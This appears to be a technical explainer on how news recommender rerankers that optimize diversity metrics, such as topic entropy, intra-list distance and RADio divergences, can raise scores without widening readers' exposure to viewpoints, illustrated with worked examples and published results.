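# Goodhart effects when news recommenders optimize diversity metrics

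## News diversity metrics, rerankers and Goodhart's law

Many news websites and apps use recommenders, software that picks and orders some of the stories each reader sees. Recommenders tend to serve more of whatever a reader already clicks on, so researchers and publishers have devised diversity metrics, formulas meant to score how varied a recommended list is. These metrics can be used to compare recommenders after the fact, or as a goal, with an algorithm choosing articles to raise the score.

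The second use can make a diversity metric less reliable. The metric is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. The goal here is usually viewpoint exposure, the range of positions on an issue that a reader encounters in the articles shown. A proxy may track its goal well enough while nobody acts on it, then stop doing so once an algorithm optimizes it. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

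### How a recommender fills a list

The recommender chooses articles from a large candidate pool, also called the supply. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, puts the BBC's output at around 200 items a day, which would take more than three hours to read at one minute each.

The recommender gives every candidate article a relevance score for each reader. Content-based methods score an article highly when it resembles what the reader has opened before, while collaborative filtering scores it highly when readers with similar habits opened it. Recent neural recommenders combine the two. In most of the systems discussed below, the score estimates how likely the reader is to click, so "relevance" means predicted interest rather than importance as an editor would judge it. The recommender then sorts the articles by score and shows the highest-ranked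 ones.

Similar articles get similar scores, so a reader who opened three football reports may get ten more. Researchers complained of monotonous recommendations as early as 2001. According to Vrijenhoek, a later review found some notion of diversity in 62 of 183 academic papers on news recommendation published before the end of 2022.

### Trading relevance against diversity

The common remedy leaves the recommender alone and adds a second step. A reranker is an algorithm that reorders or replaces items in a recommended list to meet an added objective. As *Re-ranking Based Diversification* (2019) points out, rerankers are popular because they plug into an existing system as post-processing. For a list $R$ of $n$ articles the objective is typically of this form:

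$$F(R) = (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R} \mathrm{rel}(i) \;+\; \lambda\cdot \mathrm{div}(R)$$

The first term is the average relevance of the list, the second is its diversity score, and λ (lambda) is the weight on diversity, between 0 and 1. At 0 the reranker changes nothing, and at 1 it ignores the reader's interests. Some papers, including *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (Carraro and Bridge, 2024), apply λ to relevance instead, so a λ of 0.8 can favor diversity in one paper and relevance in another.

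An invented example shows how λ, the weight on diversity, affects which articles are chosen. Suppose a recommender must choose two of three articles: two political stories with relevance 0.9 and 0.8, and a sports story with relevance 0.5. The diversity score is 1 if the chosen articles differ in topic and 0 if they don't. The political pair has an average relevance of 0.85 and a diversity of 0, while the best mixed pair has an average relevance of 0.70 and a diversity of 1. Their total scores are equal when λ = 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13. At any higher λ, the sports story replaces the second political story, which adds a topic but not necessarily another viewpoint.

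Realistic candidate pools are too large for a reranker to compare every possible list. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) used data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet with 155 candidates per visit, which gives about 1.6 quadrillion ways to pick ten. Rerankers therefore build the list greedily, following steps that Carraro and Bridge set out. The algorithm starts with an empty list, calculates the objective's value with each remaining candidate added, adds the best one, and repeats until the list is full. Filling ten places from 155 candidates takes 1,505 of these calculations.

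The greedy list isn't always the best one, but *Re-ranking Based Diversification* notes that, for a broad class of these objectives, its score is at least a fixed fraction of the best attainable score. The best-known greedy reranker is Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR), which penalizes a candidate by its similarity to the most similar article already chosen. Carbonell and Goldstein introduced MMR for document search, and *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) later gave it some theoretical support.

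These methods optimize whatever definition of diversity is put into the term $\mathrm{div}(R)$. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) used MMR on opinion articles with a distance based on how each article frames its issue, but the same code would also run with a distance based on word counts.

### Entropy, intra-list distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence

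Three formulas recur in that slot. Entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over categories. If $p_k$ is the share of the list in category $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A list of four articles, with two on politics, one on sport and one on health, has topic shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Four political articles would have an entropy of zero, and four articles on different topics would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four articles.

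Intra-list distance (ILD) needs no categories, only a distance $d$ between any two articles. It is the average distance between all pairs of items in the list:

$$\mathrm{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

ILD is the average distance between pairs of items in a list, so three articles whose pairwise distances are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 have an ILD of 0.5. Vrijenhoek traces the formula to work by Vargas and Castells in 2011 and calls it the closest thing the field has to a standard. It is appealing because it works for films and job candidates as well as news. The formula does not specify how to measure the difference between two items, which in news is usually done by comparing the words of two articles. It also does not specify how much diversity is right, although people who use it tend to assume that more is better.

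Both formulas depend on the list alone. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the list with something outside it. It is a symmetric measure, from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, of how far two distributions differ. Write $Q$ for the shares in the list, $P$ for the shares in the comparison, and $M$ for the average of the two:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

Suppose the supply divides evenly between two positions on a tax reform and the list contains only one of them. Then $P$ is (0.5, 0.5) with entropy 1, $Q$ is (1, 0) with entropy 0, and their average (0.75, 0.25) has entropy 0.81. The divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. Some authors report the square root, here 0.56, because it meets the mathematical requirements for a distance. The related Kullback-Leibler divergence is also common. It has no upper limit, and its value changes when the two distributions are swapped.

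### What different democracies ask of a list

Researchers with backgrounds in media law and political theory have found such formulas too narrow. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, which is variety as a computer can measure it, from normative diversity, which is diversity judged by the standards a theory of democracy sets for the news. The main attempt to measure normative diversity is DART, a set of five measures that Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Recommenders with a mission*.

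Calibration measures how far the topics or difficulty of the recommended articles depart from what the reader has read before. Fragmentation compares readers with one another and rises as they see fewer news stories in common. Activation measures whether the articles' tone is emotional enough to stir people to act. Representation covers which opinions appear in a list and how balanced they are. Alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority or marginalized groups among those speaking in the articles.

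These five metrics originally had their own formulas and incompatible scales. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) puts them in a single framework, which expresses news diversity metrics as rank-weighted divergences between a list and a target distribution, the mix of topics or viewpoints with which the list is compared. The target may be the supply of articles, the reader's history or the lists of other readers, and articles near the top of the list count for more. Designing a metric means choosing a feature, a target, and whether the divergence should be low, high or somewhere in between.

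That last decision is political. DART draws on four models of democracy that the legal scholar Natali Helberger applied to news recommenders. On the liberal model citizens know best what they need, and a recommender serves them by following their tastes, celebrity news included. The participatory model expects citizens to take part in public life, so the media owe them the important stories in a form they can follow. Deliberative theorists put the weight on argument between opposing views, calmly presented and on equal terms. Critical theorists suspect that calm, and ask for room for voices that the powerful drown out. The RADio paper sets out what each model implies:

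| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, by topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, by complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

The entries are divergences, so "low" calibration means a close fit to the reader. For representation, "reflective" means that opinions appear in proportion to their prevalence, "equal" gives each the same share, and "inverse" favours the rare ones. The target value for complexity is low in the liberal and participatory models, and the other two have no particular target. In every other row, at least two models have different target values. Vrijenhoek and colleagues in 2020 expected low fragmentation from a critical recommender,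 but that cell is blank in the later table.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on MIND, a dataset that Microsoft released from its MSN News site. It covers a million randomly sampled, anonymized users between October 12 and November 22, 2019, and records which articles each of them saw, which they clicked and what they had read before. The researchers compared several neural recommenders trained on those clicks with a random selection and a selection of the most popular articles. On topic calibration, the neural recommender NRMS scored 0.57 and the random selection 0.66. On this measure, a liberal editor would prefer NRMS, while a participatory editor, who wants readers drawn out of their habits, would prefer the random selection.

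MIND is a limited test of democratic ideals because the DART measures apply mostly to hard news, while about 30% of MIND's articles are about sport and many others cover lifestyle or entertainment. The dataset also has no viewpoint labels, so the researchers had to estimate viewpoints from the text. Vrijenhoek (2024) concedes in *RADio-*, a later guide to the code, that the methods they used were known to be inexact.

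RADio's representation metric measures how far the mix of views in a list diverges from the supply, but not which views the list favors. A high value can therefore mislead even an editor following the critical model, who would seem to want one. Suppose 70% of the available articles carry the dominant view and 30% a marginal one. A list that inverts those shares has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.12 from the supply, while a list with only the dominant view has 0.17. This is a calculated example, not an observed failure, but it means that a reranker set to raise the divergence could choose the second list, which is the opposite of what the critical model is for. In 2020, Vrijenhoek and colleagues had already advised against simply maximizing the divergence, for the related reason that very small differences between distributions can yield very large Kullback-Leibler values. They proposed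 inverting the target instead, so that a score near zero means success whichever model the editor picks.

Later work recognizes that neither a higher nor a lower diversity score is inherently better. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) says this when it reports RADio scores. *D-RDW* (2025), a comparison of news recommenders and rerankers, sets a target value for each metric and ranks the systems against those targets.

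### From yardstick to target

Vrijenhoek and colleagues present RADio as an evaluation framework to use alongside existing measures, and say they do not aim to set thresholds for what counts as diverse. They also say that the metrics would "ideally" become optimization targets, and suggest a reranker that brings a reader's recommendations into line with the chosen distribution over time. They thought this would first require more theory. Most rerankers use distances between individual articles, whereas a divergence describes the whole list.

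Kruse and colleagues have already taken that step for simple features. They aligned recommendations from Ekstra Bladet with two target distributions over news categories such as crime, sport and opinion. The first target was the mix of categories in editor-supplied lists, and the second gave every category an equal share. They compared their own method, which adjusts the recommender's probabilities, with CaliRec, a greedy reranker that optimizes for the target directly. Both methods have a parameter λ that ranges from no alignment to full alignment.

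CaliRec hit the equal-shares target almost perfectly, cutting the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the top ten articles from 4.87 to 0.03. But over the same range of settings, the share of the candidate pool that reached at least one reader fell from 88% to 77%. CaliRec came less close to the target when it used the editors' mix, where the divergence fell from 3.80 to 0.50 at best and rose slightly at stronger settings. Alignment with the editors' mix slightly improved the prediction of clicks, while alignment with equal shares generally worsened it.

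In these measurements on news, a reranker brought a divergence score close to zero for at least one target. The measurements cover only categories. The experiment did not test whether readers of the adjusted lists would have seen more positions on crime or immigration.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that in 1970 Goodhart and Crockett asked whether the money supply predicted changes in output and prices. Their first results suggested a fairly stable relationship, but it did not last. In a 1975 paper on the British experience, Goodhart generalized that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases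 to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

Goodhart's law is too imprecise as a slogan to predict much. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They add that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. In a reranker, λ is part of that power. The size of the pool is too, because a larger pool contains more extreme lists. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The news examples that follow are illustrations, not findings.

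Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever a measure is imperfect. If the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, selecting the highest proxy values also selects for large errors. In a news list, the articles with the highest scores for an unusual viewpoint will include a disproportionate number that the software has misread. When goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an article that scores two points above average on the proxy is on average only one point above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable, but it is often mild, because in this simple case a higher proxy still means a higher goal on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough that the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, a higher proxy goes with a lower goal among the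 top scorers.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system into a range where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary lists, a reader who gets several topics may well see more opinions than one who gets only football. But Ekstra Bladet sorts its articles into eight editorial categories, so an eight-article list with maximum topic entropy has exactly one article from each, which leaves little room for two sides of the same dispute. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply.

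Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, political stories that name many parties often do so because they report an argument. If a newsroom attaches the names of all parties to every political story, a score that counts names will rise, but readers will not encounter any more arguments. This can happen even if nobody misunderstood the original correlation, which was real until the newsroom intervened.

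In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit a metric for their own aims. For example, a publisher who learns that a reranker favours rare topics can file a routine story under a rare label to get it into the list. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this form with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warned in 2024 that outside parties could learn to use the researchers' own metrics to boost content that suits their purposes.

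## Embedding distance and topic labels reward superficial variety

Topic entropy and intra-list distance (ILD) are easy to calculate for news because publishers usually label articles by topic and a program can compute the distance between two articles from their text. Nobody has to judge what an article argues. Recent evaluations still rely on such scores. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for comparing news recommenders, reports ILD by article category alongside the RADio metrics, and *D-RDW* reports ILD based on cosine distance, treating higher values as more diverse. A reranker that maximizes these scores will produce varied lists, but the articles may differ only in subject matter or vocabulary, leaving the range of opinions as narrow as before.

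### Topics without opinions

This invented example compares two lists of ten articles. The first covers a single policy, with five articles in favor and five against. All ten share a topic, so the list's topic entropy is 0, but its viewpoint entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two sides. The second has two articles on each of five topics, and both of its political articles support the policy. Its topic entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and its viewpoint entropy is 0. A reranker that maximizes topic entropy will choose the second list, whose readers see only one side of the argument.

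A reranker can remove one side of a debate one swap at a time. If it replaces one opposing article in the first list with a football report, topic entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits, while viewpoint entropy barely falls, from 1 to 0.99. If it also replaces the other four opposing articles, each with an article on a new topic, topic entropy reaches 2.16 bits and viewpoint entropy falls to 0. Topic entropy would also be 2.16 bits if the five remaining political articles were split three to two, so the diversity term doesn't reward keeping both sides. The choice then depends on relevance, which may well favor the side the reader has mostly clicked on.

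Topic variety can be valuable in itself. An editor who follows the participatory model, for example, may prefer five topics to one. Problems arise when recommender designers use topic entropy as a proxy for viewpoint exposure.

Finer labels help up to a point. Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025), in *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, argue that single-aspect metrics miss differences in framing, the angle from which an article presents its subject. Their example uses lists of four articles drawn from two topics (climate and immigration) and four frames (health, culture, security and economy), with topic and frame weighted equally in the distance. The ILD is 0.33 when only the topic varies, 0.42 when only the frame varies, and 0.75 when both vary. The list that varies only the frame would score 0 on topic distance alone.

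But the combined score can still go up when no topic appears in more than one frame. If the example had four unrelated topics instead of two, a list with one article on each, every one in a different frame, would score 0.92. A frame is also different from a position, since two articles can both treat immigration as an economic question and disagree about whether the economy needs it. Reiter-Haas and Lex acknowledge that the most diverse list tends to be very different from the best one, because their example leaves out the reader, the context and the quality of the information.

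### Different words, same opinion

Measuring the distance between texts doesn't require labels. Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculated ILD this way on the MIND dataset, alongside their RADio metrics. For ILD, they used TF-IDF, which represents an article by its words and gives more weight to words that are frequent in that article but rare elsewhere. They then compared these word profiles using cosine distance, which is 0 when two profiles have the same proportions and 1 when the articles have no words in common.

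The four neural recommenders had ILD scores between 0.984 and 0.990. Vrijenhoek and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a method that can't recognize synonyms will find little similarity between any two texts. A list of the most popular articles scored lower, at 0.918. The researchers suspect that popular articles on MSN News are often about sport or lifestyle and share a vocabulary, but they did not investigate this. They had no ILD score for the random selection, which had the highest divergence on every RADio metric.

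What this ILD measures is variety of tokens, the individual words of a text. Consider three invented sentences:

- Parliament should raise the fuel duty.
- Parliament should not raise the fuel duty.
- Ministers ought to increase petrol tax.

The first two sentences disagree but differ by only one word, so their cosine distance is 0.07 when every word has equal weight. The first and third express much the same demand but share no words, so their distance is 1. A reranker that chooses two of the three by maximizing word distance would never choose the first two, even though they disagree.

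The problem persists with real articles, even though they are longer and TF-IDF plays down common words. Opposing articles about one policy tend to share names and technical terms, while a political report and a recipe share little vocabulary. Word distance can therefore behave like a topic label, scoring a change of subject higher than a disagreement.

The MIND figures are measurements on news, but they do not show a Goodhart effect, because Vrijenhoek and colleagues scored finished lists and did not rerank them to raise ILD. The metric also had almost no room left to rise. Recommenders trained to predict clicks were already within 0.02 of the maximum, and the four differed by only 0.006, which is very weak evidence of which one offers more points of view.

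Embeddings handle synonyms better. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually from a neural network, that represents an item so that similar items are close together. A good text embedding would put "fuel duty" close to "petrol tax", which would remove some of the false variety. But it would not ensure that opposing articles are far apart, because the distance between two embeddings can also come from subject, style or length, and ILD adds all of these together.

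### Averaging favors the extremes

Even if the distances measured opinions perfectly, ILD could still be higher for a list with fewer distinct opinions. Suppose a program could place every article about a policy on a line from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favor). A list with positions {0, 0, 1, 1} has six pairs, four at distance 1 and two at distance 0, so its ILD is 0.67. A list with positions {0, 1/3, 2/3, 1} has an ILD of only 0.56, although it contains four distinct positions instead of two.

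This happens because a gap on the line adds to the distance of every pair it separates. In a list of four articles, the middle gap separates 2 × 2 = 4 pairs and each outer gap separates 1 × 3 = 3. Widening the middle gap by narrowing the outer ones therefore always raises ILD, until the middle articles reach the ends. With ten articles, placing five at each end gives an ILD of 0.56, while spacing them evenly gives 0.41. The first list gives a reader five articles from each extreme and none that propose a compromise.

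In *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) studied this weakness by comparing ILD with dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items in a list. They selected items to maximize one score, then checked the selection's score on the other.

They found that choosing a list for dispersion guarantees it a share of the highest possible ILD, but a list chosen for ILD can have zero dispersion. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two items in the pool, and $d^*_k$ the highest dispersion that a list of $k$ items can reach. The list with the highest dispersion has at least $d^*_k/D$ of the highest possible ILD, and a list selected greedily for dispersion has at least $1/k$ of it. Their proof that ILD offers no such guarantee uses a line with many copies of an item at each end and single items in between. When the list is as long as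 the number of distinct positions, the list with the highest ILD consists entirely of copies from the two ends, so its dispersion is zero. Greedy selection for ILD also picks duplicates.

A proof of this kind only shows what can happen in the worst case, so Ohsaka and Togashi also ran tests on real data. They used about 995,000 film ratings from MovieLens and 4,200 reviews of magazine subscriptions from Amazon, and measured distance in two ways. Feedback distance compares items by who rated or reviewed them, while genre distance compares their genres or product categories. They greedily selected up to 128 items and averaged the results over all list sizes from 2 upward. They also tested 1,000 random points in an ellipse. This table shows the dispersion of each selection as a share of what greedy selection for dispersion itself achieved:

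| Data and distance | Selected by ILD | Selected by Gaussian ILD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, feedback | 0.424 | 0.818 | 0.053 |
| MovieLens, genre | 0.153 | 0.911 | 0.000 |
| Amazon, feedback | 0.211 | 0.360 | 0.001 |
| Amazon, genre | 0.378 | 0.926 | 0.137 |
| Points in an ellipse | 0.041 | 0.272 | 0.185 |

On the films and magazines, maximizing ILD achieved 15% to 42% of the available dispersion, which was better than random selection. On the ellipse, it did worse than random selection because it picked points from the two ends and none from the middle.

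On the four film and magazine tests, by contrast, lists selected for dispersion had 94% to 98% of the ILD of lists selected for ILD. A well-spread list can thus have nearly the highest ILD, and pursuing the last few percent brings in near-duplicates. This resembles extremal Goodhart, in which a metric stops tracking its goal near the top of the scale. But Ohsaka and Togashi tested films and magazines, not news, and their benchmark was a second geometric score, not people's exposure to viewpoints. Items that count as "duplicates" by genre distance also share only their genres and may be very different films.

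The third column of the table, Gaussian ILD, is their proposed repair. It replaces each distance $d$ with

$$d_\sigma = \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

and then takes the average as before. The new distance levels off at about 1.41, so once two items are clearly different, moving them further apart adds almost nothing. The bandwidth σ (sigma) sets how soon this happens. On the line from 0 to 1 with σ = 0.2, the evenly spread list scores 1.32 and the list of extremes 0.94, which is the right order. With σ = 1, they score 0.52 and 0.59, and the extremes win again.

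Ohsaka and Togashi set σ automatically from the median distance between the selected items. This brought Gaussian ILD above 80% of the available dispersion in three of the four film and magazine tests, but only to 36% on Amazon feedback. They also warn against using this version to compare finished lists, since a random selection can score as high as an optimized one.

ILD does have an advantage when a pool consists of two tight clusters. It is highest when half the list comes from each cluster, so maximizing it would balance the two sides of a dispute if the clusters matched those sides. Dispersion can't distinguish a balanced list from a one-sided one here, because any three items include two from the same cluster, and the small distance between them sets the score. In Ohsaka and Togashi's test with two circles of random points, however, all the methods, including dispersion maximization,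 chose about equally from both circles.

### Three axioms for a diversity measure

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, found the same attraction to the edges in two dimensions. They placed 16 points in a unit square. The average distance between points is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on each corner. It is 0.71 when the points are spread over the whole square, although most people would call that arrangement more diverse.

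Examples like this led them to propose three axioms that a reliable diversity measure should satisfy for lists of a fixed length:

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances between items grow and none shrink, diversity must increase.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with an item that is not already in the list must increase diversity.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in the distances must not cause a jump in diversity.

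None of the 14 existing measures they examined satisfies all three. Average distance (ILD) is monotone and continuous but violates uniqueness. Minimum distance satisfies only continuity. The share of distinct items satisfies only uniqueness, since it is the same for any list without duplicates, however similar the items are.

Without continuity, a diversity measure could satisfy uniqueness and still reward near-duplicates. Mironov and Prokhorenkova describe a score that satisfies the first two axioms by counting distinct items first and then using average distance to break ties. But an optimizer can get a near-maximal score by taking the clusters of duplicates that average distance favors and moving the items in each cluster very slightly apart. The equivalent in news would be a list of lightly reworded agency reports, each of which counts as a separate article.

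Their paper also distinguishes between using a measure to compare lists and using it as an optimization target. ILD fails at both, but a measure they call Energy works well as a target. Energy penalizes pairs of items more heavily the closer together they are, so optimizing it pushes the closest items apart. It is useless for comparing lists with duplicates because a single duplicate sends it to minus infinity.

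To show that the axioms don't contradict one another, Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two new measures that satisfy them all. One, MultiDimVolume, multiplies the distances between the items in every group of two or more from a list, so any group with a duplicate scores zero. It then adds up the largest product for each group size. On the line, the two extremes with their duplicates score 1, and the evenly spread list scores 1 + 0.22 + 0.02 = 1.24.

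Both new measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm can handle every large collection in a reasonable time. Mironov and Prokhorenkova say the measures might still be usable on small lists. A list of ten articles has only 1,013 groups of two or more, which a computer can check easily. However, a reranker would have to repeat the calculation for each candidate it considers.

A newer measure is faster for items that can be represented as points in ordinary space, as embeddings can. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, place an identical mound around each point and measure the total volume the mounds cover, counting any overlap only once. The result can be read as an effective number of distinct items. For sorted points on a line, with gaps $\Delta_i$ between neighbors and a scale σ, it is

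$$1 + \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\Delta_i^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 0.1, the two extremes with their duplicates count as 1.98 items and the four evenly spread positions as 3.57. Ban and colleagues prove that the measure satisfies all three axioms for such points. They can calculate it exactly in up to three dimensions and approximate it quickly in higher ones, such as text embeddings, which often have hundreds of dimensions. The approximation is random and can vary from run to run, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it. Whether an efficient measure exists for arbitrary distances, including those that no arrangement of points can produce, is still unknown.

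None of these results uses news articles, and all of them take the distances as given. If TF-IDF puts two paraphrases of the same opinion at distance 1, even a measure that satisfies every axiom will count them as very different articles.

### Minimum distance attracts outliers

Dispersion is the simplest way to prevent duplicates, but only the closest pair of articles affects the score, so the others can move further apart without changing it. *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) calls this weak monotonicity, meaning that a larger distance never lowers the score but may not raise it.

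Dispersion also stays at zero once a list contains two items with identical features, whatever is added later. When Ohsaka and Togashi used dispersion to diversify lists of 50 films for about 2,800 users, this happened partway through the list for most users, and the reranker then selected by relevance alone. The lists averaged 87% of the greedy maximum ILD, compared with 88% for lists selected with Gaussian ILD, but the results varied more from user to user, and some users got lists with little diversification. Topic labels would make this a frequent problem in news, because any two articles with the same label are at distance zero.

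Dispersion also favors outliers, items that are far from everything else in the pool. Suppose eleven articles sit on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a page of garbled text sits at 5. Without the garbled page, the best list of three is {0, 0.5, 1}, with a dispersion of 0.5. With it, the best list is {0, 1, 5}, with a dispersion of 1. The standard greedy method is almost certain to select such an outlier because it starts with any item and keeps adding the one farthest from those already chosen. If it starts with any of the eleven articles, it picks the garbled page second. ILD has the same weakness, and here the garbled page would raise it from 0.67 to 3.33. Cosine distance on words can't exceed 1, but a text that shares no words with any other still gets the maximum distance from all of them.

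*Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (Pietracaprina, Pucci and Zanon, 2026) treats this weakness as a purely mathematical problem. Following an earlier proposal, it excludes the $z$ items in the pool that are farthest from their nearest neighbors and chooses the list from the rest. Its algorithm guarantees a dispersion slightly below half the best possible without the outliers. The guarantee depends on knowing $z$ in advance and on a clear gap between outliers and ordinary items.

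A news pool may not have such a gap, and two copies of the same garbled page would pass the filter because each is the other's nearest neighbor. The harder problem is that an article can be isolated for good reasons. A recipe among political reports is far from its neighbors, but so is the only article that argues for an unpopular position. A reranker that maximizes dispersion may choose either of them if there is no filter. The filter may remove both, including the article that an editor following the critical model would most want readers to see.

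## Irrelevant articles and small samples raise divergence scores

RADio compares a list with a reference outside it, which intra-list distance (ILD) can't do. But a high divergence only means that the list differs from that reference, possibly in ways that leave readers no better informed.

Suppose 30% of the available articles support a tax reform, 30% oppose it, and 40% are recipes. The table shows how far four possible lists diverge from that pool. The scores in the table and the rest of this section are square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the version Vrijenhoek and colleagues use.

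| List of ten articles | Divergence from the pool |
|---|---|
| 3 for, 3 against, 4 recipes | 0 |
| 5 for, 5 against | 0.49 |
| 10 recipes | 0.63 |
| 10 for | 0.70 |

A reranker that maximizes divergence would prefer ten recipes to a balanced debate, and ten articles on one side to either.

Some researchers treat higher as better for this kind of metric. *D-RDW* targets large divergences from the underlying dataset on activation and representation, and *Informfully Recommenders* gives 1 as the best achievable score on both. A score of exactly 1 would require a list that shares no category with the supply, which is impossible if the list comes from that supply. A reranker can get closest by filling the list with the rarest category.

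### Random selection scores highest on MIND

When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested six recommenders on the MIND dataset, random selection had the highest divergence on every metric. They scored the top ten articles, with more weight on those near the top:

| Recommender | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (complexity) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
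| LSTUR | 0.585 | 0.363 | 0.905 | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.413 |
| NAML | 0.571 | 0.359 | 0.884 | 0.184 | 0.123 | 0.038 | 0.409 |
| NPA | 0.584 | 0.362 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.039 | 0.407 |
| NRMS | 0.566 | 0.355 | 0.887 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.416 |
| Most popular | 0.653 | 0.348 | 0.892 | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.275 |
| Random | 0.664 | 0.398 | 0.944 | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.070 | 0.295 |

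The last column, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), measures ranking accuracy. A clicked article at position $r$ adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ points, and nDCG is the total divided by the highest total possible. It is 1 when all the clicked articles are at the top.

A random order also scores well above zero on nDCG. If a reader clicked one of 20 candidates, it would average 0.35, so random selection's score of 0.295 doesn't show that the ranking reflects the reader's interests. Recommending the most popular articles scored similarly, at 0.275. Vrijenhoek and colleagues attribute the similarity to the many articles with one click or none, which often left the popularity recommender to choose at random.

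Random selection scored about twice as high as the neural recommenders on representation, a metric meant to reflect viewpoints. Vrijenhoek and colleagues imagine a media organization that wants a small section called "A different perspective", run on critical principles. The organization would look for high representation and alternative voices, and random selection scores best on both. But they reject the conclusion that random selection suits critical norms, calling it "moot". They then suggest that developers could improve these scores by adjusting the trade-off between targets or even by optimizing the metrics explicitly. The second option would optimize directly for the scores on which random selection did best.

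### Why random lists differ from the pool

Random selection ignores party and topic, so its lists should match the pool on average. They do match on topics. News made up 31% of the articles shown to readers in the MIND training data and sport 11.6%, and each had the same share of the top five places in the random lists. In the first version of their paper (2022), Vrijenhoek and colleagues described the random baseline as an approximation of a diverse set of recommendations.

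RADio scores each list separately and then averages the scores. Since a divergence can't be negative, lists that lean in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose a large pool of articles is split evenly between two positions and each reader gets ten at random. Only about a quarter of readers get exactly five of each. Across all readers the two positions are equally common, yet the average divergence is 0.11. It would be 0.56 with one article per reader and 0.03 with a hundred.

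A standard approximation shows what drives this inflation. For $n$ articles drawn at random from a large pool with $K$ categories, the average squared score is about

$$\frac{K-1}{8n\ln 2}$$

as long as the list is long compared with the number of categories. More categories raise it, and a longer list lowers it. Rank weights also raise it because they make the score depend mainly on the first few articles. With RADio's weights, a list of ten varies about as much as an unweighted list of five or six.

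The MIND results show signs of this effect. In a separate analysis of six days of training data, Vrijenhoek and colleagues scored each recommendation together with the top five articles from earlier recommendations, giving more weight to recent ones. Topic calibration scores then fell over time by an average of 0.06 for the neural recommenders and 0.03 for random selection. Random selection doesn't use reader data, so its improvement can't come from better personalization. The researchers attribute the drop to larger sets of articles being more likely to include small categories, whose absence the formula penalizes heavily. They also found lower calibration scores for readers with longer histories, as one would expect if short histories are noisy too.

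However, small samples can't explain why random selection scored so much higher than the others. The lists of popular articles were just as long and came from the same candidates, but their representation score was only 0.127, compared with 0.258 for random selection. None of the other recommenders was designed to balance political parties, so it isn't obvious why they would match the pool better than chance. The gap is even larger with Kullback-Leibler divergence, where random selection scored 1.12 on representation and the others between 0.10 and 0.12. That measure is especially sensitive to missing categories, so the random lists may have left out whole categories more often.

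Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't explain the gap. They mention in a footnote that the random selection happened later in their pipeline than the others, so they had no ILD score for it, but they don't discuss whether selecting later affected its divergence scores.

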